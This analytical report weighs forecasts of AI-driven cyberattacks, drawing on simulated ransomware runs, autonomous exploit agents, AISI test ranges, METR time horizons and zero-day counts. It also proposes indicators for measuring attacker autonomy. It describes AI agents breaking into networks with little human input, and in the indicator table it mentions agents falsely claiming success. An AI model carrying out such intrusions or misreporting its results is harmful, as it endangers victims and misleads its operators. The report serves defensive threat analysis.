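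The same post reported that Unit 42 had simulated a ransomware attack, from entry to exfiltration, in 25 minutes. The company called this a hundredfold increase in speed, which fits a comparison with the two-day average in its 2024 cases. But in one in five cases, real attackers had taken less than an hour, so the simulated attack was less than 2.4 times as fast as theirs.

*Cloud CISO Perspectives* (deSouza, 2025) published more specific predictions for 2026 from Google's staff in December 2025. One adviser, Crystal Lister, expected the first sustained campaigns in which AI found and exploited flaws by itself, faster than defenders could patch them. exploit_agent fits the part about finding and exploiting flaws, but Google did not publish how many sites it broke into or how long it ran, so it has not been shown to be a sustained campaign. Bob Mechler, who works with telecommunications companies,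 thought 2026 might bring the first major AI-driven breach. The attacks on Mexican government bodies began within weeks of the predictions, though a person led them and most of the victims were not telecommunications firms.

Sri Gourisetti, another Google adviser, made the least dramatic prediction, which was also the most accurate. Gourisetti expected a lot of AI-written malware that would not work. The exploits for PHP flaws in October, though not malware, were mostly useless, and Gourisetti was right that AI would produce attack code faster than attackers could make it work.

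In April 2026, Sandra Joyce, head of Google Threat Intelligence, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet widespread but would come "very, very soon" (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). Two months later, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. The marked rise the NCSC reported began in September, so both warnings look reasonable. Neither warning defined the attacks precisely enough to tell whether they have arrived.

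Numerical forecasts are easier to score. Early in 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* described a forecast for METR's longest software horizon at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with the middle 60 percent of outcomes between 15 and 40 hours. Within about a month, a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and the forecaster decided the prediction had been too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to the original median, but METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so some of that accuracy may be luck.

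A forecast of slower growth has been less accurate so far. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months still equals about tenfold growth a year, although an average over many models could hide a recent slowdown. Progress on AISI's own test was also faster than the institute expected. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

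In November 2026, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. That forecast is still open, but it may come true early, since Switzerland has already confirmed such attacks on its own operators. It doesn't require autonomy, because an attack in which a person ran a chatbot's scripts on a water company's network would also fulfill it. A forecast about autonomy would have to be narrower, for example that by the end of 2027 the logs of a criminal case will show an agent going from first access to exfiltration with no human input.

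### Twenty-two zero-days in August

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026. The monthly figure had been 11 earlier in the year and averaged eight in 2025, Otto reported. If attackers exploited each flaw independently of the others, at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. Such months should be more common than that, because zero-days come in clusters. One group may use several together, and finding one flaw often leads researchers to others in the same product. Still, the increase was probably not just chance.

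The number of zero-days known to have been exploited is a poor measure of autonomy. Each one counts once, whether a person spent six months on it or an agent found it overnight, and whether it affected one victim or ten thousand. The count may have risen because AI helped attackers find more flaws, but AI has also helped defenders notice attacks they would once have missed. Attackers who expect AI to soon expose the flaws they have kept secret also have a reason to use them now, which could raise the count.

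The count leaves out much of what autonomous systems do. It excludes the flaws exploit_agent targeted, which were n-days because it worked from patches. It also excludes the zero-days that the Changsha group's lab found with agents, unless someone has caught an attacker using them.

Other evidence does not show the increase in exploitation that Google reported. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that experts had seen a surge in the discovery of flaws but no matching rise in exploitation. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. Both reports can be true, because 14 more zero-days than usual is a tiny number compared with thousands of patches.

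A single month is also too little to establish a trend, and later discoveries can change that month's count. Counts that stayed near 22 from September to December would be much more informative. The time between a patch and the first working exploit would be a better indicator of systems like exploit_agent, as long as it excluded the many exploits that do not work.

### The case for rapid growth

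The best argument for rapid growth is that models keep solving the tests people build for them. AISI's ranges went from weakly defended to hardened in eight months, and models solved both. A median run also costs only $168, so an attacker could attempt a hundred networks like Zero Energy for about $17,000, if a model without safeguards could do the same work.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that most defences assume attacker scarcity. Skilled intruders were rare and needed a lot of time, so most organisations could expect that nobody competent would target them. Agents weaken this protection even if they never invent a new technique. Anthropic similarly points out that GTG-1002 had to build its own scaffolding in 2025, while anyone can now download much of the same functionality in public frameworks such as PentAGI.

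This argument is strongest for the middle of an attack. Software can often check each step there, and AI developers can train models on tasks that software can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy, and cautioned that it may not extend to other work.

### The case that people will stay involved

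Checking results, choosing targets and making money depend on judgement, which has improved less. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding which stolen documents matter to an intelligence service requires similar judgement. In April, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that GPT-5.5 could find flaws and write exploits but struggled with the decisions involved in hacking. Zero Energy suggests that later models have overcome part of this weakness, at least when someone else sets the goal.

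*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of AI time horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. With a discount of 33, a ten-hour horizon on a benchmark would mean about 18 minutes of real work. That discount seems too large for intrusions. In the ten-hour breach that Unit 42 investigated, agents did what Unit 42 estimated was two weeks of human work, although the attacker restarted them when they got stuck.

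Human working time can limit the number of attacks even if agents become extremely fast. In the invented attack on the freight company, the operator worked three hours, so an operator with a 40-hour week could attack at most 13 such companies a week. If the agent also handled the approval and the repair, the operator would save an hour per victim and could attack 20. To exceed that, the group would have to delegate the choice of victims, the selection of files or the ransom.

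Criminals can loosen this limit by working in bulk. A search for exposed keys finds victims without anyone picking them, and a group can advertise a hundred stolen databases at once. Fear of the consequences is harder to remove through automation. Axios quotes the security executive Kevin Mandia, who expected the threat of American retaliation to deter hackers from seriously attacking critical infrastructure. States and criminals with something to lose will probably want a person to approve the riskiest targets, even when an agent could choose them competently.

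The two cases therefore differ less on break-ins than on the steps before and after them. It could become common for AI to operate unattended between first access and exfiltration while people still choose most victims and collect the money.

### Indicators that would separate the two

| Indicator | If autonomy grows rapidly | If people remain the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Longest stretch without human input | Grows from hours or days to weeks | Levels off at the next decision about targets or money |
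| Victims per operator | Rises with the number of agents | Stops rising while stolen data piles up unused |
| Hours of activity | Agents start new stages at night and on holidays | Agents wait for the operator to return |
| Time from theft to ransom demand | Shrinks along with the break-in | Stays at days or weeks |
| Agents' false claims of success | Agents catch them without help | Operators keep checking by hand |
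| Tests with defenders who respond | Agents adapt and finish the attack | Defenders stop most agents early |

AI companies could publish the first three measures from their logs, for ordinary cases as well as striking ones. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its tests. The time from theft to ransom demand can be measured without access to the attacker's model, since the victim's records usually contain both dates. This measure would miss espionage, where the victim receives no demand, and some extortionists delay their demands on purpose. But regulators that already collect breach reports could start asking for the two dates now, and would then have a baseline before attackers get the next generation of models.
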